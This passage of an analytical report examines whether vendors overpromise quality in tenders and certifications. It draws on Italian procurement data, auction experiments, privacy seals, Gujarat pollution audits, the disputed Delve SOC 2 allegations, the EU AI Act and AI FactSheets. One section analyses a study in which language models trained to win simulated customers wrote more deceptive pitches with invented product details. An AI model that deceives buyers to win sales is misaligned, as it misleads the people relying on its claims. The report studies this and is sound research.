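A committee scored each proposal on criteria such as the proposed team, technical solutions and quality control plans. Quality was worth at least half the points in 17 of the 20 tenders. The winner had the best quality score in 16 of them but the best price score in only 7, so promises about quality influenced who won more than price did.

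The better proposals tended to be cheaper, even though quality usually costs money. A discount 10 percentage points deeper was associated with a quality score almost 4 points higher on a 100-point scale, after controlling for the number of bidders, the vendor's previous wins, the scoring rule and the type of committee.

The relationship was no longer statistically significant in an analysis that instead used quality scores to predict discounts and gave larger contracts more weight. It is therefore safer to conclude only that vendors did not charge more for better promises, not that they charged less.

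Albano and colleagues suggest two reasons why vendors offered a lot for a low price. The contracts were complicated, so vendors may have been optimistic and underestimated the work. Or they may have been opportunistic, promising excellent work at a price that covered something worse because they expected the ministry to have trouble checking the quality. Albano and colleagues suspect that both played a part but cannot separate their effects.

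Another, more innocent explanation is that some companies may be more efficient than others and able to offer better work for less money.

Vendors that had already worked for the ministry promised higher quality but also charged more. Each earlier contract went with a quality score about 3 points higher, and with a discount that was about 2 percentage points smaller in the unweighted analysis. This does not fit the idea that vendors learned from earlier contracts to do the next job more efficiently. Companies could still have been efficient for reasons the study did not measure, such as better tools or cheaper staff.

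Studies of software developers are split on whether low estimates come from efficient people. In Jørgensen's 2013 experiment, developers with lower estimates tended to be more skilled. But when Jørgensen, Bergersen and Liestøl (2019) studied 104 professional developers, the least skilled gave the lowest and most over-optimistic estimates for the larger tasks. The second result may be the better guide to the Italian contracts, which were very large. It suggests that the low bids came from optimism rather than efficiency, although a company with a bidding department may not behave like a single developer.

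A fourth possibility is that some bids were half-hearted. Dozens of companies bid once or twice and never won. If they put little effort into their bids, they would have submitted weak proposals at high prices, which would make better proposals appear to cost less.

Data on the quality that winners delivered would help distinguish these explanations, since efficient vendors would have kept their promises while optimistic or opportunistic ones would have fallen short. The study had no such data. Its results are what one would expect if vendors were overpromising, but they don't establish that any vendor did.

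The Italian records also show how discounts varied with the formula used to score bids. Winners' discounts averaged about 46% when a vendor's points for price depended only on its own price, compared with 27% when the formula compared vendors' prices with each other. The paper suggests that vendors compete harder on price when they can calculate exactly what a discount will earn them. However, Consip chose the formulas, sometimes based on earlier tenders, so other differences between the contracts may account for some of the gap.

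Quality scores may also depend on who sits on the committee. Committees made up entirely of insiders gave an average quality score of 62.6, while committees that included outside experts gave 68.6 and spread their scores less widely. The authors suggest that outsiders knew less about the ministry's needs and worried more about appeals from losing vendors. The evidence is fairly weak, because the difference in average scores was not statistically significant in most of their regressions. If they are right, though, a city whose staff know little about AI might behave like the outsiders, scoring all safety claims generously and failing to separate the good ones from the bad.

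### Scoring auctions in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers can decide how efficient each vendor is. Camboni, Corazzini and colleagues (2023), in *Bidding on price and quality*, had participants play vendors in auctions with two bidders. In the main version, each vendor offered a quality q between 0 and 70 and a price p, and the higher score won:

score = 50 + 2q − p

Delivering quality q cost the winner q² / (4θ), where θ was higher for more efficient vendors. The winner's profit was its price minus this cost.

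As in Che's model of scoring auctions, each vendor does best by raising quality until any further increase would cost more than it earns in points, which here happens at q = 4θ. A vendor with θ = 10 should offer a quality of 40, which costs 40 to deliver, and one with θ = 15 should offer 60, which costs 60.

The more efficient vendor therefore offers better quality and normally charges more for it, which makes the Italian pattern harder to explain by efficiency alone. The better vendors in Italy would have needed an advantage that made everything cheaper, such as lower overheads, not just a talent for producing quality.

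In the experiment, the scoring auction gave the buyer less than theory predicted. It should have given the buyer the best deal, but an auction in which the buyer fixed the price and vendors competed only on quality did just as well. An auction on price alone did worst. Participants bid more erratically when they had to choose both price and quality, so the contract went to the less efficient vendor more often. Camboni and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the task. Participants made smaller errors in further versions that limited one of the two choices to two options.

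When participants competed only on quality, they offered more of it than the theory predicted, even though the rules forced the winner to pay for everything it had offered. Overpromising was therefore impossible in the experiment, so its favourable result for quality-only auctions probably doesn't extend to safety claims that nobody enforces.

Some field evidence suggests that scoring bids on quality as well as price works when quality is easy to check. Camboni and colleagues describe a study by Lewis and Bajari of more than 1,300 highway projects in California. For some, the state scored bids on both price and the number of days the work would take. Those projects cost more but finished much sooner, and the researchers estimated that the benefit to drivers far outweighed the extra cost. An AI system's safe-response rate is much easier to dispute than the number of days until a road reopens.

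### Language models trained to win customers

None of the studies so far involves AI. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether competition makes language models less honest, but the AI in its experiment was the seller rather than the product.

They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which are far weaker than the leading models of 2026. Each model read a description of an electronic product from Amazon and wrote sales pitches for it, under instructions to stay true to the description. Another language model played twenty customers, each with a short biography (one was Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*). The customers compared two pitches and chose which product to buy.

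El and Zou then trained the sellers in two ways. In the simpler one, the model learned to imitate the pitches that most customers preferred. In the other, it also learned to predict the customers' comments. The trained models wrote pitches for 1,024 new products, and a third language model, GPT-4o, judged whether each pitch was deceptive. Human labels agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of 20 sampled pitches.

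One example shows what the judge was checking for. The untrained model did not mention what a watch case was made of. After the simpler training, the model mentioned "high-quality materials". After training on comments as well, it wrote that the case was silicone, which the product description did not mention.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The table gives the results for both kinds of customer. The gain in sales is how far the trained model's share of sales exceeded 50% when it competed against the untrained model.

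| Model and training | Customers | Gain in sales, points | Deceptive pitches, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, preferred pitches | Biographies | 0.1 | 0.91% → 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and comments | Biographies | 0.5 | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Llama, preferred pitches | Biographies | 6.3 | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and comments | Biographies | 5.9 | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Qwen, preferred pitches | Demographics | 4.0 | 1.17% → 1.27% |
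| Qwen, pitches and comments | Demographics | 7.8 | 1.17% → 1.23% |
| Llama, preferred pitches | Demographics | 8.8 | 2.44% → 2.70% |
| Llama, pitches and comments | Demographics | 7.1 | 2.44% → 3.58% |

The paper's abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of Llama. One version gained 6.3 points in sales and produced 5.7% more deceptive pitches, while the other gained 5.9 points and produced 14% more.

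The 14% rise is also very small in absolute terms, from about 23 deceptive pitches in 1,024 to about 27. GPT-4o judged the pitches three times, flagging 18, 26 and 26 of the untrained model's pitches as deceptive, and 28, 26 and 26 of the trained model's. The counts for the two models differed only in the first round.

The baseline rates also suggest how noisy the measurements are. The untrained Qwen, which no customer had yet influenced, had a rate of 0.91% in one experiment and 1.17% in the other. That gap is larger than some of the increases that El and Zou attribute to training.

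Still, deception rose in all eight cases. Pairs of cases share a baseline, so the eight are not independent, but noise alone would be unlikely to produce an increase in every one. The most convincing case is the last row of the table, where all three counts for the trained model were higher than all three for the untrained one. Training models to win these customers probably made them somewhat less honest, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

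It is less clear that deception helped the models sell. With the first set of customers, Qwen became more deceptive but sold hardly any more. El and Zou also had people compare pitches from the untrained Llama and the version trained on comments. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, so its persuasiveness carried over to humans. But deceptive pitches were so rare that most of this advantage must have come from something else, such as better writing.

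The same training had larger but less consistent effects in another setting, where the models wrote social media posts about news articles. After training on comments with the biography-based audience, the share of posts that contained invented figures rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for Qwen but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for Llama.

The simulated customers saw only the pitch and could not check it, much like an evaluator who scores written bids without trying the product. El and Zou note that real customers might know enough to penalise invented claims, which could make honest pitches more successful.

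If a vendor trained a model on its past bids and rewarded it for the ones that won, the model might learn to overstate the product's safety, even if everyone at the company wanted accurate bids. El and Zou's results make this plausible, but their experiments involved consumer electronics, not tenders or safety claims.

### What a direct test would look like

None of these studies compared a promised level of AI safety with the level a buyer received. Jørgensen's experiment can isolate honest error because the developers were not competing for the work. The vWorker records can link low bids to failures, but they can't prove that one caused the other. The Italian records can show what vendors promise when promises help win contracts. Laboratory auctions can show how people respond to a scoring rule when they have to deliver what they promise. El and Zou's experiment can show whether rewarding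 sales changes what a model writes, but not how often real vendors exaggerate.

Jørgensen's design is probably the most useful one to borrow for AI. Researchers could record the safe-response rate that each vendor claims in a real tender, then test every vendor's system, including the losers', on the same unseen questions. The average overstatement across all vendors would measure their general bias, and any overstatement by the winner beyond that average would measure the effect of selection. The researchers would also need the results of the vendors' own pre-bid tests to distinguish optimism from deceit.

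Such a study should be much cheaper for chatbots than for custom software. Jørgensen needed 20 developers to complete five tasks each, whereas five chatbots can answer a thousand questions in an afternoon.

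## Evidence from certification and audit schemes

Researchers can check a certifier's judgement by measuring again what the certifier assessed, much as Jørgensen checked developers' estimates. The best evidence of this kind comes from privacy seals on websites and pollution audits in India. Neither involved AI, but both test the theory's predictions that lax certificates attract weak applicants and that auditors are lenient with clients who choose and pay them.

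### Privacy seals on websites

In the 2000s, TRUSTe was the best-known organisation certifying that websites handled personal data properly. Sites paid up to $7,999 a year for its seal, and Microsoft and eBay both displayed it. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examined whether sites with the seal were more trustworthy than sites without it.

He looked up roughly 530,000 popular websites in data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. Its software entered a new email address into every form it found and counted the messages each address received. It also installed programs from the sites on a virtual computer and scanned them for spyware. Other tests checked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites.

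Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. That position gave him a reason to think well of its data, but automated tests are unlikely to be harsher on sites with a seal than on sites without one.

He compared TRUSTe's seal with a stricter one from BBBOnLine, which belonged to the Better Business Bureau, an American network that handles complaints about companies:

| Seal | Certified sites | Untrustworthy ones | Rate | Rate among all other sites |
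|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% | 2.5% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe's seal was more common among untrustworthy sites (0.38%) than among trustworthy ones (about 0.17%). Chance is not a plausible explanation, because if TRUSTe-certified sites had been untrustworthy at the same rate as sites in general, there would have been about 23 untrustworthy sites with the seal instead of 50.

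A better objection is that sites with sign-up forms or downloads have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests, and may also be more likely to want a privacy seal. When Edelman looked only at these sites, TRUSTe's members still did worse, but the gap was smaller. His regression results imply that roughly 7% of the members in this group were untrustworthy, compared with 5% of the non-members. This is probably fairer than comparing 5.4% with 2.5%.

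TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments and users' complaints. By Edelman's account, it had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything or lose its seal. Its terms and conditions prohibited users from relying on its certifications.

In reply to an early version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. It also objected that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy. Edelman had singled out four sites on TRUSTe's certified list as untrustworthy. TRUSTe said that two had since left the programme, that it had never certified the third, which was listed because of a database error, and that the fourth would have to submit its software to a new certification programme.

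In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman replied that the two sites that had left the scheme had held their seals for at least 8 and 13 months. One of them, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts, and an email address given to it received 485 messages a week. Several near-identical sites were also listed by mistake, and some of the incorrect entries had been up for at least 17 months.

The 12% rejection rate is weak evidence of strictness, because strict and lax schemes can have similar pass rates. TRUSTe's point about privacy is stronger. Its rules did not limit how many emails a site could send or forbid bundled advertising software, so a site could follow every rule and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. But Edelman cites an earlier study of 200 sites in which certified sites' privacy policies allowed more invasive data collection than those of uncertified sites. The seal may therefore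 have been a bad sign even for privacy.

BBBOnLine examined its applicants more closely. Applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and meet about three dozen privacy rules. At the general rate, it would have had seven bad sites, but it had three. The difference is encouraging but, with so few sites, not statistically significant.

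The stricter seal did poorly commercially. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates when Edelman checked, and had a backlog of applications. It later closed the programme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined. The Bureau scrutinised sites less for its reliability seal, which had about 50,000 members. Edelman found those members somewhat less trustworthy than the sites with the privacy seal.

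TRUSTe's members also seem to have become less trustworthy over time. Using archived member lists, Edelman found that none of the 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 members in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. (The 2006 figure is below 5.4% probably because it includes members too obscure for the list of popular sites.) He had to judge the early members by how they behaved years later, so the trend is less certain than the main result.

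Edelman's explanation is that reputable companies founded TRUSTe and gave the seal a good name, and that users were slow to notice when less trustworthy sites joined. The same could happen with a new AI certificate. Its first holders may well be careful vendors who would have been safe without it, and their good record would be weak evidence about the vendors who apply once tenders award points for it.

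The study does not show that the seal made anyone behave worse. About 95% of TRUSTe's sites passed SiteAdvisor's tests, so users would have gained very little by avoiding every site with a seal, but it was a mistake to treat the seal as a reason to be less careful.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Edelman compared sites that had chosen to apply for a seal with sites that had not, so he could not show what would happen if certifiers worked under different rules. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) could test this in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, because the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, let them change the rules for about half the plants in an audit scheme.

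Since 1996, Gujarat had required certain polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and sent a report to the regulator. On paper, the scheme had sensible safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

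But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, while a proper audit cost around 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. At those prices, auditors were presumably skipping some measurements and making up the readings. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it hardly reviewed them. Industry sued unsuccessfully to have the audits scrapped because the regulator was not following up on them.

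The trial covered 473 plants in the regions around the state's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit, whatever the report said.
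3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew that this could happen.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

An auditor's accuracy score was the average gap, in standard deviations, between their readings and the repeat readings, with air and water pollution weighted equally. Average pay stayed at 45,000 rupees with the bonus. But a team that audited its full quota of 15 plants under the scheme would earn 262,500 rupees (about $5,250) more if it ranked in the top half for accuracy than if it ranked in the bottom quarter.

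Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors that this might happen. Duflo and colleagues could then compare what auditors reported with what someone else found at the same kind of outlet or chimney. These are the results across all pollutants, worked out from their regression estimates:

| | Old rules | New rules |
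|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors reported as within the legal limit | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings that the colleges found within the limit | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| False reports of compliance (the difference) | 28.8% | 5.4% |

The new rules therefore removed about four-fifths of the false reports. Some of the control plants in this comparison were not chosen at random, because the researchers gave priority to plants whose auditors also worked under the new rules. The auditors' own reports over the whole two years, which don't have this problem, also suggest that false reporting fell, since they were 15 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new rules.

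The readings in the old reports also clustered suspiciously just below the legal limit. For airborne dust and soot, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough for a plant to pass but not so low as to raise doubts. Only 19% of the colleges' readings fell in that range, and 59% were over the limit. Honest readings could also cluster there if plants cleaned up just enough to pass, but then the colleges' readings would have clustered there too. A city that requires a safe-response rate of 95% and receives many claims between 95% and 96% should be suspicious for the same reason, and it would need to retest some of the chatbots to find out whether its suspicion was right.

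In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two sets and found that a firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance under the new rules. The same people, with the same training and equipment, gave more accurate reports when the plant no longer chose or paid them and somebody might check their work. Replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones therefore does not explain the improvement.

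More accurate reports also led to less pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Most of this reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few very dirty plants in the control group account for part of the difference. With the most extreme 1% of readings capped, the reduction was 0.11 standard deviations.

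The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. This fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. In the year before the trial, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants at least once. A truthful audit therefore threatened a very dirty plant much more than one slightly over the limit. An accurate audit of a chatbot would probably do less to improve its safety if the city did not intend to penalise the vendor or end the contract.

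#### What the trial cannot separate

The trial introduced random assignment, central payment, higher pay and repeat readings together at every plant under the new rules, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. A government that adopted only the cheapest of these could not tell from the trial what result to expect.

Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some repeat readings. If nobody repeated the readings, an assigned auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. If the fee did not cover the cost of the measurements, an independent auditor would still have a reason to skip them. The argument is persuasive, but the trial did not test it.

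The accuracy bonus started a year after the other changes, so there is separate evidence about its effect. The pollution auditors reported had been falling at plants under the new rules, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just as the bonus began. It stayed flat at the other plants. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful. But the researchers did not randomise its timing, so anything else that changed for those plants at the start of the second year could also have caused the jump.

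The trial lasted two years, and a permanent scheme would give plants and auditors more time to find ways around it. About 30% of plants in each group filed no audit report in a given year. Auditors continued to announce their visits, so a plant could run its cleaning equipment just for the visit.

Much of the design could work for AI. A public body could assign testers to vendors, pay them from a fund that all vendors contribute to, and have someone else repeat a fifth of the tests. But Gujarat had legal limits for each pollutant and a standard way to measure them. Two honest testers could easily disagree about whether a chatbot's answer was safe, and an accuracy bonus might then reward them for sharing the checker's opinions. Vendors also update their systems, so a different result two weeks later might come from a new version rather than a careless tester.

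### The allegations against Delve

Outside the trial, companies still commonly pay their own auditors. ProPublica has reported that cloud companies pay the assessors who examine them under the US government's approval scheme for cloud services. The government makes the final decision there, so it can still reject a service that a lenient assessor has passed. A private company that asks a vendor for a SOC 2 report, the accountant's report on security controls, usually has no such second check.

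Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sold software and services to help companies obtain SOC 2 reports and similar attestations quickly. In March 2026, an anonymous writer who claimed to work for one of its clients accused it of faking much of the process. According to *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), the investigation began after someone emailed hundreds of clients to say that a publicly accessible spreadsheet had exposed their audit reports, and several clients then compared notes.

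An auditor is supposed to design the tests, weigh the evidence and reach a conclusion independently. DeepDelver's central allegation is that Delve wrote the tests and conclusions itself, that the reports were nearly identical across clients, and that audit firms signed them without doing the work. More than 99% of clients in the preceding six months allegedly went through two audit firms.

DeepDelver also alleges that the platform supplied the client with finished minutes for board meetings that never took place, a ready-made list of ten risks, and three simulated security incidents, all of which the client could simply accept. The platform offered a public "trust page" listing the client's security measures before the client had done any compliance work. The page mentioned a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break into a system) and data-recovery exercises that, the writer says,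 never happened.

The alleged price is reminiscent of Gujarat. The quote started at $15,000 for SOC 2 alone. After the client mentioned a competitor, it fell to $6,000, with ISO 27001 certification and a 200-hour penetration test added. Even if everything else had been free, $6,000 would have paid only $30 an hour for the penetration test. A low price does not prove that anyone skipped the work, but a buyer who knew about this one would have had good reason to ask whether all the work was done.

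DeepDelver also admits that the client adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate because it lacked the time to rewrite them, and that the trust page helped it close deals. This admission makes the account somewhat more believable. It also suggests how a vendor can overpromise without anyone there intending to deceive a buyer, when the company needs a report to make sales, a supplier offers ready-made answers, and correcting them would take a week.

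Delve disputes the accusations. It attributed the similarities between reports to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, and denied steering clients to a few audit firms. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that Delve said customers can choose their auditor. According to DeepDelver, Delve also blamed jealous competitors for the attacks on it. Several clients announced that they were moving to rival platforms, which shows that they had lost confidence but not that the allegations are true.

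The allegations against Delve were still unresolved in May 2026. Fortune's *Greenboard raises $15.5 million Series A* (2026) described the company as facing allegations, and Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* said the situation was still unfolding. Until a court, regulator or professional body establishes what happened, the case is evidence of how such a scheme could work and how little of it clients' customers could see, but not proof that Delve ran one.

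The template defence is partly plausible, since auditors reuse wording and two companies using the same cloud service may need many of the same controls. But a template would explain identical descriptions better than identical judgements, because companies with different staff, software and customers should not normally face exactly the same risks or need the same tests.

The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, takes a similar position. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) describes new guidance for accountants who inspect other firms' work. It does not mention Delve, but it warns that some firms rely too heavily on outside compliance platforms and produce SOC 2 engagements with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and testing procedures. An engagement fails to meet professional standards if the firm has not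 tailored the work to the client's risks.

The guidance also says that reviewing a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. When reviewers see warning signs, such as an unreasonably short timeline, they may pull about five engagements led by different partners and compare the reports with each other and with the previous year's. This is sensible because a copied report can look good on its own. For the same reason, a city that receives one report from one vendor is badly placed to spot copying.

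The guidance shows that the profession considers copied audits a real risk, but there is no good estimate of how common they are. The law-firm commentary published by Mondaq suggests they are not the norm but acknowledges that nobody can tell. In Gujarat, engineering colleges checked the auditors' readings by going back to measure the chimney smoke again. Nothing similar exists for SOC 2, where peer reviewers examine only the auditor's files.

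Even a properly conducted SOC 2 audit can go out of date. An IANS expert points out that the most thorough version tests whether particular controls worked during a limited period.

### Who assesses AI systems

AI certification works in much the same way. A vendor that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate hires a firm to audit its risk register, impact assessments and other processes for managing AI. This is the payment arrangement that went wrong in Gujarat, and judging whether a company manages its risks adequately leaves more room for leniency than reading a pollution meter. However, none of the evidence from seals or pollution audits shows that ISO/IEC 42001 auditors are lenient.

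The EU's AI Act will soon require "high-risk" AI systems to go through a conformity assessment, a check that they meet legal requirements, before they go on the market. For most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, the provider assesses its own system, although the term "conformity assessment" suggests close outside scrutiny.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
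| Most listed uses, including hiring, education, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied the relevant European standards; otherwise an outside body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already need a safety assessment, such as medical devices | Whoever the rules for that product require | 2 August 2028 |

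The EU originally planned to start the duties for listed uses in August 2026 and those for regulated products in August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed both.

A provider that assesses itself follows a procedure called internal control. It checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, then examines its technical documentation to decide whether the AI system does too, including on accuracy, robustness and human oversight. It also confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark, which European consumers know from toys and kettles. If it later changes the system substantially, it must repeat the assessment.

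If the city buying the housing chatbot were in the EU, a version that judged whether residents qualified for housing benefit would probably count as high-risk, while one that only answered their questions probably would not. The vendor could assess even the high-risk version without review by an outside body.

One reason to allow self-assessment is that few outside bodies have much experience of assessing AI, and requiring an outside assessment for every hiring tool could produce a backlog like BBBOnLine's. Another is that providers who assess themselves still have legal duties. They must keep the documentation for the authorities, and can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower), if they breach their obligations. As in the earlier model of deliberate inflation, the deterrent effect depends heavily on how likely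 the authorities are to find the problem.

Requiring an outside body to assess biometric systems would not remove the conflict of interest either, because the provider can generally choose the body. The Act makes an exception for systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, which the public authority that supervises the market assesses itself. This resembles the first part of the Gujarat reform, since the provider cannot choose a lenient assessor.

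Because the duties have not started, nobody can yet compare providers' assessments with independent tests of the same systems. Researchers could start with Edelman's method and run the same tests on hiring tools with and without a CE mark, or compare self-assessed biometric systems with ones that an outside body has approved. Until they do, buyers should treat the CE mark on a self-assessed system as the vendor's own safety claim, with a legal penalty if it is found to be false.

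## What AI vendors tell public buyers

Most of what a public buyer knows about an AI product comes from the vendor. Many American cities and counties now collect this information on a standard form, the AI FactSheet, and researchers have studied how vendors fill it in.

### The AI FactSheet

The FactSheet grew out of a problem in San José, California, where vendors hesitated to answer city staff's questions about privacy and data use, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. Staff in other governments had the same concerns. About 50 agencies met in November 2023 to start what became the GovAI Coalition, which published the FactSheet in March 2024. More than 300 public bodies now use it.

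The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* has 23 open-ended questions, which vendors can answer in any format. They cover what data the vendor used to train and test the system, how well it currently performs, when it performs poorly and what kinds of errors it makes. They also cover whether anyone has studied the system's accuracy or bias, and whether the agency can read the study. A vendor that answered these questions fully would give a city most of what it needs to judge a claim such as "99% safe".

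In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 forms that vendors had submitted by October 2025, using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit. The rubric covers the system's purpose, training data and testing, and how the company governs its AI. On each topic, a form gets 1 for little or no relevant information, 2 for partial information and 3 for substantive information. Two researchers scored the forms independently and settled disagreements by discussion. Both had expertise in evaluating AI, so the low scores probably reflect gaps in the answers rather than a failure to understand them.

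Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 forms scoring 3. On training data, 22 forms scored 1, 10 scored 2 and only 7 scored 3. One vendor wrote that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods", which is too vague to explain how the data was collected.

No form scored 3 on testing, and 21 of the 39 contained no performance results. Of those 21, 18 mentioned some measure of performance, such as accuracy, without giving a figure. The forms that gave figures typically described the test data only as "internal" or "proprietary". No vendor reported a result on a publicly available dataset.

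One office chatbot vendor wrote that its system "demonstrates high accuracy based on internal validation tests" and customer feedback, and scored 1. Another reported that 79.5% of its chatbot's answers were accurate and addressed the question, against a target of 90%. That vendor scored 2 because it gave a result but did not explain the test.

The second vendor arguably deserves more credit than its score suggests. It kept the result it measured separate from the result it hoped for, whereas an optimistic vendor would have written 90%. But an evaluator who scored the two forms on general impression might well prefer the one that claimed "high accuracy" to the one that reported 79.5%.

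Even a form that includes a figure may not help a buyer much. One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". If the vendor had tested 100 questions chosen at random, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for 1,000 questions. The vendor might also have chosen easy questions, or used the test questions to improve the system. A buyer should discount a noisy claim more than a precise one, but it can't do that without knowing how the vendor ran the test.

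For the housing chatbot, a vendor could score 3 by stating that an outside tester asked the current version 1,000 questions from residents in June, that two housing officers judged 941 of the chatbot's answers safe under an attached definition, and that the vendor repeats the test before every update. This would take three or four lines on the form.

When asked about performance, some vendors described business benefits instead. One reported a 70 to 90 percent reduction in the time it took to write a report. A buyer would also want to know how many of the faster reports contained mistakes.

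Large AI developers also publish claims that outsiders cannot check. *From Claim to Check* audited 61 claims by 12 developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that many vendors build on. It could directly verify 21% of the claims using only the information released with them. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure and lack of access to the material needed to repeat it.

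### Why vendors hold back

Kuehnert and colleagues also interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies. Several of the vendors saw the form as a chance to advertise. The coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry, and one vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its entry. This may explain why some forms read like brochures. Vendors wrote that one product would "revolutionize government operations" and that another offered "tireless, and patient support".

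The public registry also made vendors cautious. An earlier version of the form, the GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, carried a warning that vendors' answers might become public. Even without the registry, competitors can use public records laws to request what a vendor sends to a government. One vendor feared that answers "could get right into your competitor's hands". Another would not describe its methods because "that's our edge". Vendors also worried about legal risk.

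Some vendors could not answer because they build on another company's model, such as GPT-4, and don't know what data that company used to train it.

These reasons explain some of the gaps better than others. Dependence on another company's model is a good explanation for missing information about training data, but a vendor can test its own chatbot without knowing what the underlying model was trained on. Trade secrecy is a good reason to withhold the instructions that make a chatbot work well, but a weaker reason to withhold its failure rate, because a rival would learn very little from that about how to build the product.

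However, a rival's sales team could quote a published failure rate. If one vendor publishes a rate of 5% and its competitor writes "high accuracy", the more open vendor may look worse. A precise figure is also easier to hold against a vendor later. Some vendors may have given no results because they had never measured any, which a buyer could not tell from the form.

One vendor worried that openness would help competitors, but also thought that companies that share more get better opportunities in state and local government. Most of the vendors supported more rigorous evaluation, partly because it would help them stand out. One would expect this from vendors with good products, but any vendor can express support for rigour in an interview.

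### Why buyers struggle to challenge the answers

Some buyers don't know what to ask. Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities and heard several stories of vendors that left out basic information unless someone requested it. One city bought a chatbot service without discussing with the vendor the risk that it would give people false information. A finance specialist in the FactSheet study wanted to know only how the product solved the problem, not the technical details. That is a sensible priority, but whether a chatbot for tenants solves the problem depends partly on how often it gives wrong answers.

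Other buyers ask for figures but cannot judge them. A privacy manager told Johnson and colleagues that her department asks vendors for a model's R-squared, a measure of how closely its predictions fit the data, and then wonders, "How do we know if [what is reported] is good?" She and others wanted clear thresholds. The available guidance is designed to let each city set its own, because cities differ in how much risk they will accept.

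English councils have similar difficulties. *Spending wisely* (Machirori and Studman, 2024), a paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, draws on interviews with 29 experts from 19 organisations and a workshop with 17 participants. Machirori and Studman heard that many council buyers lack the skills to interpret the technical information in suppliers' tenders. Councils also know little about how to evaluate AI once they have it, so they increasingly leave the job to suppliers, who "mark their own homework". *Buying AI* (2024), the institute's review of 16 guidance, policy and legal documents, found little practical advice on how to question suppliers, for instance by requesting data for testing.

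The Open Contracting Partnership, a non-profit that works with governments around the world, similarly found that many agencies are buying ready-made AI tools without the expertise to vet vendors' claims. Its findings, reported in *Governments risk “expensive failures” without smarter AI procurement, new report warns*, draw on interviews and workshops with more than 50 practitioners and experts.

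These sources agree, which is good evidence that the problem exists in more than one country. They do not show how common it is, because none of them surveyed a representative sample. The English interviews also included suppliers, regulators and academics, so some of the evidence about council staff is other people's opinion of them.

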